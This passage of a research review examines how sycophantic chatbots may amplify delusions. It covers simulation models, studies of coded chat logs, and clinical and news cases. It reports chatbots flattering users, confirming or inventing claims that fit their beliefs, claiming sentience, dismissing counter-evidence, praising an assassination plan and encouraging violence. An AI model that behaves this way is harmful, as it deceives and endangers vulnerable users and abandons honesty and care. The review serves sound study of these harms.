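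The Vanderbilt figures support this view. The number of patients there who had AI-themed delusions but no record of chatbot use equaled the number whose psychosis a chatbot had made worse. Other causes also appear in individual cases. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a man with delusions about AI who had used it heavily at work. He had also been taking hormones and sleeping very little, and drugs had made him psychotic before. Pierre and colleagues say the news coverage may be partly a moral panic.

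A television broadcasts the same programme whether or not a viewer believes that it is about him, whereas ChatGPT answered Ms. A's questions about her brother with new material that fitted her hopes. The history of technology can explain why her delusion involved an AI, but not how those replies affected her conviction.

The categories of amplifier and cause also overlap, because amplifying a delusion is a way of causing harm. A chatbot might bring forward an episode that was going to happen anyway, make it more severe, or persuade a patient to refuse treatment. None of these would necessarily change the number of people who ever become psychotic, so the lack of a wave of cases in Torous's clinic doesn't rule them out. The two transcripts make it believable that a chatbot could make an episode more severe or persuade a patient to refuse treatment. The best clinical evidence for the claim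 that chatbots make healthy people psychotic is the three catalyst cases at Vanderbilt, and its strength depends on how well doctors knew the patients' earlier lives.

Better evidence would require both medical records and transcripts. In January 2026, UCSF (2026) announced a study with Stanford University that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. If the records are detailed enough, researchers could check whether a patient's symptoms began before the conversations turned strange.

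## Models of the feedback loop between user and chatbot

The logs of Ms. A and of the man who took psilocybin show a chatbot encouraging a delusion, but not whether the delusion would have grown as strong without encouragement. Researchers have approached this question indirectly, by modeling conversations in which they control everything the user and the chatbot do.

### The proposed loop

Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop that can begin with an ordinary worry. Suppose a man writes that his colleagues are trying to exclude him, and a sycophantic chatbot agrees that it sounds deliberate. He takes this as a second opinion from a knowledgeable and sympathetic outsider, although the chatbot is largely repeating his own view. He becomes surer and words his next message more strongly. The conversation now contains both his stronger claim and the chatbot's earlier agreement, which makes a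 stronger reply more likely. After many rounds, both can end up far from the original worry, even though no single message changed much.

Dohnány and colleagues think that attachment to the chatbot strengthens the loop. A user who feels understood may talk more to the chatbot and less to other people, and so lose chances to check what it says. They admit there is little direct evidence for this. They cite one study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious, so seeming knowledgeable may matter more than seeming to care. They also expect some users to be more susceptible than others. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence, so the same agreeable reply could move them further than it would other users.

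In their simulation, copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, held 300 conversations of ten turns each. The simulated user began each one by saying that the team had gone to lunch without inviting them and that it felt intentional. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid reply from the user, with a coefficient of 0.374, where 0 means no relationship. The user's effect on the chatbot was slightly larger, at 0.450.

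The user's influence on the chatbot is the more trustworthy of these two results, because a real copy of GPT-4o-mini was responding to the paranoid text. The chatbot's influence on the user is what matters for belief capture, but the "user" here was another copy of the same model, presumably just as ready to go along. A real person told that the lunch was a plot might dismiss the idea and end the chat. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a later study of real logs from 19 users, does favour influence in both directions.

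### How a chatbot could mislead a rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether the loop needs any faulty reasoning by the user. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who changes her confidence by exactly as much as the rules of probability require. In their example, she is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous or safe, and the truth is that they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

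1. The user states an opinion. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot draws two news headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming.
3. The chatbot reports a headline. If the reply is impartial, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. If the reply is sycophantic, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make the headline up.
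4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

The model uses the symbol π for the probability that a reply is sycophantic. The user assumes that π is zero, so she treats every headline as a fair sample of the news. Her update rule is:

new odds of "dangerous" = old odds × (chance of this headline if vaccines are dangerous ÷ chance of it if they are safe)

An alarming headline has a 60% chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 40% chance if they are safe, so it multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. A reassuring one divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds and hears three alarming headlines in a row, her odds rise to 1.5, 2.25 and then 3.4 to 1, and her confidence rises from 50% to 60%, 69% and then 77%. Once she has heard 12 more alarming headlines than reassuring ones, she is over 99% confident. Chandra and colleagues call this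 a catastrophic spiral, because someone that sure might cancel a vaccination.

The table shows the chance that the next headline she hears will be alarming. The figures follow from the rules above.

| Her confidence that vaccines are dangerous | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic half the time | Always sycophantic | Always sycophantic, but limited to true headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 40% |
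| 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| 77% | 40% | 59% | 77% | 53% |
| 92% | 40% | 66% | 92% | 60% |

With an impartial chatbot, the chance that the next headline is alarming stays at 40% whatever she believes, so she usually ends up believing the truth. With a chatbot that is sycophantic half the time, a single alarming headline is enough to raise her confidence to 60%, where the next headline is as likely to be alarming as reassuring. Above 60%, the headlines tend to strengthen her false belief, and this tendency grows as she becomes more confident.

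Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They became more common as π rose, and were already significantly more common at 0.1. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became certain that vaccines were dangerous and the other half that they were safe. The researchers also tested a chatbot that made up headlines at random instead of fitting them to the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals at every value of π above zero, so flattery added to the harm done by false information.

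These users were all identical, and only luck in the early exchanges determined which half ended up deluded. If real spirals are at all like this, even a complete description of the user and chatbot beforehand would leave much of the outcome unpredictable. The transcript could become informative after a few exchanges, once the conversation had started to lean one way.

The user in the model is also isolated, because the chatbot is her only source of news. If the arithmetic is extended so that she hears one honest headline from elsewhere for every message from an always sycophantic chatbot, the effect is the same as halving π. With five honest headlines per message, the news as a whole would not tend to push her further towards the false belief at any level of confidence. These results assume that she trusts the outside source as much as the chatbot, whereas high-control groups teach their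 members to trust outside sources less than the group.

### Facts and warnings as remedies

Chandra and colleagues tested one remedy, limiting the chatbot to true headlines, though it could still choose between the two it had drawn. A fact-checker would find nothing false in what it reported. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot reports an alarming headline whenever at least one of the two is alarming, which happens 64% of the time. If she says that they are safe, it does so only when both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. The last column of the table combines these figures. At even odds, she is no more likely to hear an alarming headline than she would be from an impartial chatbot, but the chance passes 50% when she is about 71% confident that vaccines are dangerous. Spirals were less common with this chatbot but still increased with π.

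The other remedy, warning the user, worked much better. A warned user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π as she goes, so she can discount its messages. The advertising news site PPC Land notes that the chart of results for warned users only goes up to 1.5%, compared with 60% for the others. Spirals among warned users were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and became less common from 0.6 upwards, because constant flattery is easy to detect. When the researchers combined the two remedies, the truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that made things up. They suspect that selective truth leaves fewer signs of sycophancy.

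Chandra and colleagues emphasise that even an ideal reasoner remains vulnerable, but the user in their most striking results calculates perfectly from a badly wrong assumption about how the chatbot chooses its replies. The warned user is a fairer test, and her risk was low for a mathematical reason. Someone who starts at even odds and correctly understands how her source might behave can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood only about 1% of the time, averaged over all the values of π that she considers possible. The model therefore supports warnings more strongly than the paper's title suggests. It is less certain that people use a warning as well as the simulated user did. Chandra and colleagues point out that Allan Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy and carried on spiralling.

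A warned user might still affect other people. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, added a friend who talks to the user afterwards and assumes she is an ordinary honest informant. Warned users were almost never deluded themselves, but their effect on the friend was 85 to 95% as large as that of unwarned users. This resembles a folie à deux that starts with a chatbot, but it may reflect lost information more than spreading delusion, because Konigsberg measured the effect against a user who had talked to an impartial chatbot and had probably learned the truth. A warned user who remained unsure would have less truth to pass on, and the difference would count as contagion.

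### Two other models

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a chatbot that offers examples fitting whatever the user has guessed. Averaged over many users, beliefs move neither towards the truth nor away from it, but each user becomes more confident in her initial guess.

They tested this on 557 people with a puzzle about a hidden rule. Everyone saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and then received two more sequences from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Someone who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel confirmed, although the new sequence fits both rules. With the default GPT-5.1, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. Among people whose chatbot was instructed to make them feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% found it, so the choice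 of examples seems to have mattered more than praise. The evidence is mixed, though, because participants whose chatbot was set up to confirm their guesses did not do significantly worse than those whose chatbot was set up to challenge them, and dropouts were most common in the group that saw random numbers. A wrong guess about a number puzzle is also much easier to give up than a delusion.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat belief as something that changes continuously, like the position of a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys. In the simplest version, where the user starts out neutral, the equation is:

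dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

Here H is the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the false belief, so it is zero when she is undecided. The term with r pulls her back towards being undecided, and the term with a pushes her away. When a is greater than 2r, being undecided is unstable, so any small leaning grows until she settles on one side. Strong enough evidence from outside can move her back.

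The strength of the push, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery, so the loop stops if either is close to zero. A very sycophantic chatbot would have little effect on someone who ignores compliments. If that is right, counting compliments in a transcript will predict belief capture poorly unless one also knows how the user responds to them.

Near the threshold, Ghosh and colleagues' equation produces weaker convictions than the "unshakeable" ones they describe. If a is 20% above the threshold, the user settles at about 74% confidence, and at twice the threshold she reaches about 90%. Nobody has measured a or r in a real person, so we cannot tell where actual users would fall.

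### From a possible mechanism to real users

A model of this kind can show that a mechanism is possible and doesn't depend on a particular weakness. The work of Chandra and colleagues, for example, makes it hard to maintain that only careless thinkers could spiral. A model can also isolate the effect of one factor, as the comparison between flattering and random falsehoods did. But Konigsberg says that his model demonstrates a mechanism in idealised reasoners and does not measure its effect in human populations, and the same is true of the other models.

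As a forecast, the model by Chandra and colleagues would be far too pessimistic. They cite measurements that put π between 50% and 70% for leading models. At 50%, the rules above imply that roughly three in ten unwarned users would end up certain of the falsehood. Nothing suggests that ordinary users are harmed at anything near this rate. According to OpenAI figures quoted in *An Echo Chamber of One*, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, including people whose illness has nothing to do with the chatbot. That figure is far lower than three in ten, although the two measure different things.

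Part of the explanation may be that the estimate of π is too high. Batista and Griffiths report that in the same measurements, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one only 14.7% of the time. If π were that low, an alarming headline would never be more likely than a reassuring one, however sure the user was, and a spiral would require an unlikely run of alarming headlines. Real users also rarely spend 100 messages on a single claim. They start with firm opinions about many things, and they get other evidence from friends, search engines and jobs. If the mechanism is real, these are the most likely reasons most people are safe from it, and their absence should be a better warning sign than sycophancy alone.

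### Is it a folie à deux?

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, find Dohnány and colleagues' comparison with folie à deux "more figurative than accurate". On their reading, the chatbot is the primary and would have to be psychotic, which makes no sense for software. The user is also a poor fit for the secondary. Lasègue and Falret distinguished the insanity of the primary from the mere "absurdity" of the secondary, who has picked up a strange belief without being insane, but many of the users in news reports seem to have had a psychotic illness of their own.

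This is a good objection to casting the chatbot as the primary, but often the user brings the idea, as Ms. A did. Her chatbot looks more like a secondary, because it had no illness, it went along with much of what she wrote, and a new chat without stored memories would have contained no trace of the belief. A secondary can also keep a primary ill, as the daughter in Geneva did when she visited her mother. But in Brooks's case, the idea of a discovery came from ChatGPT. The roles therefore depend on the conversation, and a transcript may show who raised the idea first more reliably than the memories of two relatives.

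If separation works as the classic account predicts, users who got the belief from the chatbot should often recover just by no longer using it, while users who brought the belief to the chatbot should not. Brooks recovered without any reported treatment, and Ms. A needed an antipsychotic. Two cases can't establish a rule, but researchers could test the prediction by recording who introduced the belief in a larger set of transcripts and following the users after they stopped.

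A remaining problem is that a chatbot may not believe anything. Dohnány and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character who has beliefs. Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, go further and argue that a folie à deux does not need two believers. In their view, it is a relationship in which the user supplies the belief and the emotional investment, while the chatbot supplies confirmation and keeps the story going. To do this, the chatbot only has to stay coherent and responsive.

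Brosnahan and Lipińska also explain why a chatbot's disclaimers might fail. Its objections feel like a formality because, unlike a friend, it doesn't put a friendship at risk by disagreeing. They give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that it understands her. It replies that it does not understand things as people do, and later mentions that it follows guidelines. She concludes that someone is restricting what it can say, and takes its denial as evidence that it does understand her. They describe the user as being in a double bind, because she has to ignore what the chatbot is to carry on, but leaving feels like abandoning someone. This plausibly explains how a user could feel pressure to stay even if the chatbot never pleads with her.

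Their argument is philosophical, as they acknowledge, and it preserves the comparison partly by loosening its requirements. If one believer and one agreeable partner are enough, the description also fits a king and his courtiers. Chandra and colleagues suggest the "yes-man" as a human parallel, along with pairs of teenagers who make each other more anxious by constantly validating each other's worries. The claim that users don't register a chatbot's resistance is also too strong, since Brooks gave up his belief after Gemini rejected it, though he may have listened because Gemini had not spent weeks building the theory with him.

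Nielsen and Osler agree with this defence that a chatbot has no perspective or stake of its own and so cannot correct a user as another person would. They worry less about particular false beliefs than about "existential drift", in which a user still feels in touch with a shared world while moving into a private one. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the old diagnosis is a helpful name for this. It is unhelpful as a diagnosis because it would misdescribe the software and perhaps the patient, but it is still a useful source of questions, such as who introduced the belief and what happens after separation.

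### What a recruiter wants and what a chatbot does

Comparing chatbots to recruiters raises a similar problem. The Unification Church already had a doctrine to teach, and its members asked newcomers about their interests in order to keep them. A chatbot can ask the same questions and show the same warmth without any doctrine to teach. The chatbot simulated by Chandra and colleagues only validated whatever the user had just said. They note that it had no goal of convincing her of anything, yet false certainty emerged over many such replies.

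The case of Jaswant Singh Chail shows that a chatbot can behave much like an extremist recruiter without having a recruiter's aim. In 2021 Chail set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. The plan was his own, but according to Nielsen and Osler, his chatbot "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika had called it "very wise" and said that it was impressed that he was an assassin. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) argues that the chatbot took part in his reality rather than only reflecting his beliefs. People with delusions often do not act on them. A partner who treats a delusion as real could turn it from a private experience into a shared one, which might make action more likely.

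The company behind the chatbot still has something to gain from the user. Dohnány and colleagues point out that companies face commercial pressure to increase engagement, and that how far a chatbot encourages companionship is partly a design choice. Nielsen and Osler note that OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable with GPT-5, then made it friendlier again after users complained that it was cold. OpenAI gains if a user enjoys the conversation and returns, but it gains nothing, and may well lose, if he believes he has broken encryption.

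This difference in aims should affect what people end up believing. A recruiter leads people with many different opinions to one doctrine. A chatbot that only echoed its users would strengthen each user's own idea, so their beliefs would have little in common. The reported cases fall in between. They differ in detail, but many involve the belief that the chatbot is sentient or that the user has made a great discovery. Chatbots may therefore contribute some of the content, although users could also have picked up these themes from films, the news and one another.

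Anyone who looks for recruitment tactics in a transcript can't rely on intent. A message that praises an assassination plan is dangerous whether or not its source intends the plan to succeed, so a useful coding category has to describe the message and its place in the conversation.

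## What real chat logs show

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 message codes and applied them to the chat histories of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Each code defines something a single message can do, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, far more than the short extracts in case reports.

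### Nineteen harmed users

Some of the 19 answered a survey that Moore and colleagues ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, the support group whose reports Morrin and colleagues analysed. Yang and colleagues interviewed many of the same people, so the interviews and the logs are not separate samples. The interviewees' accounts agreed with their logs, which makes the logs more credible.

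The researchers left out chat histories that showed no sign of delusion. This made sense for a study of delusional spirals, long exchanges in which user and chatbot messages reinforce a delusion. But it removed people who felt harmed without becoming deluded, and they would have been the closest thing to a comparison group.

One user's history accounts for 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total, while five users supplied a single conversation each. To keep the heaviest users from dominating the results, the researchers calculated how often each code appeared for each user, then averaged the 19 rates. Among the chats where they could identify the model, 81% were with GPT-4o and 12% were with GPT-5.

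Members of the team read samples of the logs, listed recurring themes and cut an initial 53 codes to 28, keeping those that seemed worrying and were fairly common. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each message fitted each code's definition, with the three previous messages included as context. This was a reasonable way to describe these conversations, but because the codes were chosen partly for being common in these logs, a code's high rate is weak evidence that it predicts anything.

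### The six patterns in the messages

The table matches the six patterns with the nearest codes from Moore and colleagues. The match is loose because they did not design the codes to test these patterns.

| Pattern | Nearest code | Average rate | Users with at least five such messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or severed outside ties | User expresses isolation | 1.6% of user messages | 16 of 19 |
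| | Chatbot claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% of chatbot messages | 17 of 19 |
| Affection and praise | Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 19 of 19 |
| | Chatbot expresses friendship | 10.8% of chatbot messages | 18 of 19 |
| | Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% of chatbot messages | 14 of 19 |
| Claims of special significance | Chatbot gives the user or the user's ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 19 of 19 |
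| Dismissal of counter-evidence | Chatbot explains away counter-evidence | 2.7% of chatbot messages | 16 of 19 |
| Stepwise commitment | None | | |
| Pressure against leaving | None | | |

Praise has the highest rate but may be the least informative. The definition includes remarks like "Great idea" and simple reassurance, which GPT-4o probably gave most of its users, whether or not they were harmed. The researchers' wider category of sycophancy covers more than 70% of chatbot messages, but it includes restating what the user has just written, which good listeners also do.

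Grand significance is a more promising candidate. It covers only claims that the user or an idea has historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, not ordinary encouragement. Such claims are presumably rare when people use a chatbot for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet. The true rate may be well below 37.5%, because human coders rejected most of the labels they checked.

The grand significance code also overlaps with the outcome. The codebook uses a message telling a user "You birthed the age of conscious emergence" as an example of both grand significance and a chatbot endorsing a delusion. To test grand significance as a predictor, researchers would therefore have to count only messages sent before the user adopted the belief.

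The low rate for dismissing counter-evidence is hard to interpret because it is a share of all chatbot messages, and a chatbot can dismiss counter-evidence only when some has come up. If it came up in 3% of exchanges, the chatbot dismissed it nearly every time, but if it came up in 30%, the chatbot usually did something else. No code records how often counter-evidence came up, so the coded logs can't show which is closer to the truth.

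A few such messages may also have an effect out of proportion to their number. One user, who had come to think the chatbot was sentient, showed it articles and comments from people the user knew. The chatbot dismissed this material and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". The Unification Church similarly used Satan to explain a parent's objections. The user still had outside ties and brought those people's doubts into the conversation, but the chatbot made the doubts easier to ignore.

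The codes capture very little about users' relationships outside the chat. The isolation code applies only when users explicitly say that they currently feel alone, misunderstood or cut off. It excludes past loneliness and practical solitude, such as working from home. A user who had seen nobody for a month but never mentioned it would not be coded as isolated. The 1.6% rate therefore doesn't mean that these users had plenty of company, and it doesn't contradict the 57% of Human Line Project reports that mentioned isolation.

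None of the 28 codes covers a chatbot that discourages a user from seeing or trusting other people. The nearest is the claim of a unique connection, which includes messages like "I'm the only one who gets you". A chatbot can say this without advising the user to avoid other people. The study therefore can't show how often chatbots tried to separate users from their families, which is one of the main things former members of high-control groups report. The study also has no general code for the opposite, a chatbot suggesting that the user talk to a friend.

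Stepwise commitment is missing for the simpler reason that each code applies to one message, read with the three before it, and so can't capture change over several weeks. The researchers' short summaries of each history do describe gradual change. One person first asked for career advice, later relied on the chatbot to process spiritual and romantic matters, and eventually planned a wedding with one of the characters it was playing. Another fell in love with a character while writing a screenplay.

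The summaries also suggest that users can feel pressure to stay even when the chatbot doesn't plead with them. Many users feared that "their" chatbot would be erased. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted that text into new conversations. Someone who thinks that closing a chat could destroy a conscious being has a strong reason to keep going.

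A few of the codes do concern action. Users expressed thoughts of violence against others in 82 messages. According to Moore and colleagues, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3% of these cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. Only two users sent five or more such messages, so these percentages can't be generalised. But they show that the chatbot's reply to Jaswant Singh Chail's assassination plan in 2021 was not unique.

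### Romantic messages and long conversations

After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot claimed sentience or gave the user grand significance also went with longer conversations. For each code, Moore and colleagues fitted this equation:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

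e^β₁ is the ratio of remaining conversation length with the code to remaining length without it, at the same relative point in a conversation.

That last condition makes the result weaker than it appears. At the same relative point, one conversation has twice as many messages left as another only if it is twice as long overall. For example, 200 messages remain halfway through a conversation of 400, and 100 remain halfway through one of 200. The equation therefore shows that romantic messages tended to occur in long conversations, not that they made conversations longer. Moore and colleagues accept that such topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

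Differences between users could also produce the result. Suppose one user has long, romantic conversations every night and another has short conversations about physics. In their pooled messages, romance would be associated with longer conversations, even if it had no effect on how long either user chatted.

The chatbots usually returned users' affection. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. But users endorsed delusions only about 0.4 times as often as usual in those messages, perhaps because romance and grand theories often involved different people. The researchers noticed one group of users who made fantastical discoveries with a chatbot they treated as a friend, and another who had romantic relationships with it. Affection may therefore be a better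 sign that someone will keep talking than that they are becoming deluded.

### Four pathways of influence

These rates don't show whether the user or the chatbot was leading. Mehta and colleagues, a team that includes some of the same researchers, investigated this using the order of messages in the same 19 histories. They labeled each message only by whether it endorsed a delusion, and about 15% of user messages and 29% of chatbot messages did. They then estimated how much each delusional message raised the chance of another through four pathways: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, user to the user's own later messages, and chatbot to its own later messages.

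The equation for the user's next message is:

log-odds that it endorses a delusion = baseline + β₁ × (influence built up from the chatbot) + β₂ × (influence built up from the user's own messages)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.69 to it doubles the odds. The chatbot's next message has an equation of the same form. Influence builds up and fades according to a second rule:

new influence = e^(−λ) × (old influence + number of new delusional messages)

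Each delusional message adds one unit of influence, and the total shrinks by the same proportion at every turn taken by whoever is being influenced. A larger λ means faster fading. The half-life, the number of these turns until half the influence is gone, is 0.69 ÷ λ. The coefficient β converts the remaining influence into log-odds.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life in turns | Average contribution to log-odds |
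|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Suppose a user writes that she has received a signal from the future. Her message has a strength of 5.68, which falls to e^(−1.51), or about 22%, of its previous value before each chatbot reply. At the first reply, the message adds about 1.25 to the log-odds of a delusional reply, making the odds about 3.5 times as high. It adds only 0.28 at the second reply and 0.06 at the third.

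A delusional message from the chatbot affects the user less at first than one from the user affects the chatbot, but its effect fades more slowly. It raises the log-odds that the user's next message is delusional by 0.53, then by 0.22 and 0.09 for the two messages after that. After t turns, the user's influence on the chatbot is 5.68 × e^(−1.51t) and the chatbot's influence on the user is 1.25 × e^(−0.86t), so the chatbot's influence is the larger one after about 2.3 turns.

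Mehta and colleagues conclude that users cause sharp, brief shifts while chatbots have a more lasting effect. The comparison is correct, but both effects are small by the time the chatbot's becomes the larger one. At the third turn, the user's message raises the chatbot's odds by about 6%, and the chatbot's message raises the user's by about 10%. A single reply therefore has little lasting effect, and the chatbot's influence depends on it sending many replies.

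The effect of the chatbot's support is easier to see in the user's very next message. A typical user in this model has about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion in a given message. If her previous message was delusional, the chance rises to about 10%. If the chatbot's reply also endorsed a delusion, it rises to between 15% and 16%. Even in this group of severely affected users, then, most messages that follow the chatbot's endorsement are not delusional.

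Users also differed in how strongly the chatbot influenced them. The standard deviation of this influence was 0.62, about half the average of 1.25. If the influence is normally distributed, as the model assumes, it would range from almost nothing for some users to about twice the average for others. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 19 people, but it fits Ghosh and colleagues' suggestion that the same flattery affects people very differently.

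### Why chatbots kept their own delusions going

On average, the chatbot's influence on its own later messages was by far the strongest, adding 1.09 to the log-odds, which nearly triples the odds. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, it made the odds more than seven times as high. The user's influence on their own messages was that strong less than 3% of the time.

This is partly because the influence fades slowly, so a second delusional reply often arrives before the effect of the first has worn off. Over all later turns, one delusional reply adds a total of about 4.0 to the chatbot's own log-odds and about 0.9 to the user's. Chatbots also endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as users did, so there was more influence to accumulate.

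This makes sense because a chatbot's own earlier replies are part of the text it continues. Once it has written several pages as an awakened being, another page in the same voice is likely, even if the user's latest message is only "go on". Mehta and colleagues think this habit of staying consistent matters more than sycophancy, which public discussion has mostly blamed. If so, developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one. They can do this by replaying real logs to newer models, as Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did in *DelusionEval*.

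However, the model may exaggerate the difference between chatbot and user because it resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. That is roughly right for a chatbot without memory, but a user who ends one conversation convinced that she can see the future usually remembers this when she starts the next. The model can account for her lasting conviction only by giving her a higher baseline, which doesn't count as influence, so her effect on her own later messages is probably larger than the table suggests.

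The labels could also exaggerate how long influence lasts. Gemini labeled each message with the three before it as context, so it may have been more likely to label an ambiguous reply delusional when it followed an obviously delusional message. This would make delusional messages seem to cluster more than they did.

### Why prediction over time is not proof of cause

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot influenced the user by refitting the model without that pathway. The fit became much worse, with a test statistic of 2,988, where chance alone would rarely produce a value above 8. The chatbot's messages helped predict what the user would write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages, a relationship known as Granger causality.

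With about 390,000 messages, even a modest effect will produce a huge statistic, so 2,988 doesn't measure how strongly the chatbots influenced anyone. More importantly, one event can help predict another without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm, so preventing the first event would not necessarily prevent the second.

A chatbot's delusional message could precede a user's delusional statement without causing it if both reflected something about the user that the labels missed. Suppose a man has slept three hours a night for a week and is becoming manic. He asks, "What do you think the pattern in the numbers means?" The labeling model marks this as not delusional because it is only a question. The chatbot replies that the pattern is a message meant for him, and he answers that he knew it. In the data, the chatbot's delusional reply comes before his first delusional statement,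 but he may have held the belief before he asked.

The labels describe what people write, which is only a rough guide to what they believe. A user who writes "continue" for an hour produces no delusional messages, but his conviction may be growing, so belief capture could happen without showing in what he writes. The model also leaves out chatbot messages that correct a delusion, so it can't show whether they help.

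Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could settle the question, and that trying to induce such delusions would be unethical. Their result is still better evidence of influence than the simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, in which a language model played the user. The result makes it less likely, though still possible, that the chatbots only echoed their users. Because all 19 users were deluded at some point, the study can't show why these people became deluded when others did not.

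### A million and a half ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader group in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team studied "disempowerment", the risk that a conversation leads people to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really theirs, or act in ways they would not have chosen for themselves.

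The first of these, reality distortion potential, is closest to belief capture. A Claude model rated it in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. "Severe" meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. The model rated 0.076% of conversations severe, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones.

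That figure can include a conversation in which the chatbot invented facts about something mundane, and it leaves out conversations in which the chatbot corrected a deluded user, so it does not measure the share of users who are deluded. It also counts conversations rather than people. If severe cases occurred at random, someone who had 100 conversations would have about a 7% chance of at least one. The cases are probably concentrated in a small number of users who each have many, but the researchers analysed each conversation separately and could not check this.

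The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100. Users had ended relationships, prepared public announcements or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. The true rate is probably higher, because many people would act on a belief without telling the chatbot.

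These rates are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared directly with the rate for the 19 harmed users, whose chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of messages. The two studies also covered different chatbots and used different definitions, and Moore and colleagues chose their users because they had been deluded. The contrast does confirm that such conversations are rare. But Sharma and colleagues did not count praise or claims of grand significance, so we can't tell from their data whether either predicts such conversations.

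In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, the chatbot usually validated something the user already suspected and seldom invented a false idea itself. The user then built on the validation and asked for more, and most of these conversations escalated. In one group of conversations, chatbots responded to users' suspicions of surveillance with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users treated each answer as further proof. This resembles the loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed. However, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, so many of these conversations may have been about something like an ex-partner's motives rather than a cosmic mission.

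Some conversations also touch on discouraging outside contact, which Moore and colleagues have no code for. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, the chatbot called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and gave instructions such as "you must leave" and "block them". Such messages could weaken outside ties, but some of the partners may really have been abusive, in which case leaving would be good advice. A code for discouraging outside contact would need to consider what the chatbot knew about the other person, and it usually hears only one side.

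Users could also isolate themselves. Some of the most dependent users dismissed therapy or family as useless, and some avoided other help even when the chatbot recommended it. So a transcript can show the chatbot giving good advice about seeing other people while the user becomes more isolated.

### Four factors that go with higher risk

Sharma and colleagues rated four "amplifying factors" on the same scale, from none to severe. These are conditions that are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely.

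| Factor | What it means | At the severe level |
|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | The user treats the chatbot as an authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |
| Attachment | The user forms a strong emotional bond with it | "I don't know who I am without you" |
| Reliance and dependency | The user needs it to function day to day | "I can't get through my day without you" |
| Vulnerability | The user is in crisis, isolated or going through a major change | An acute crisis or an immediate danger |

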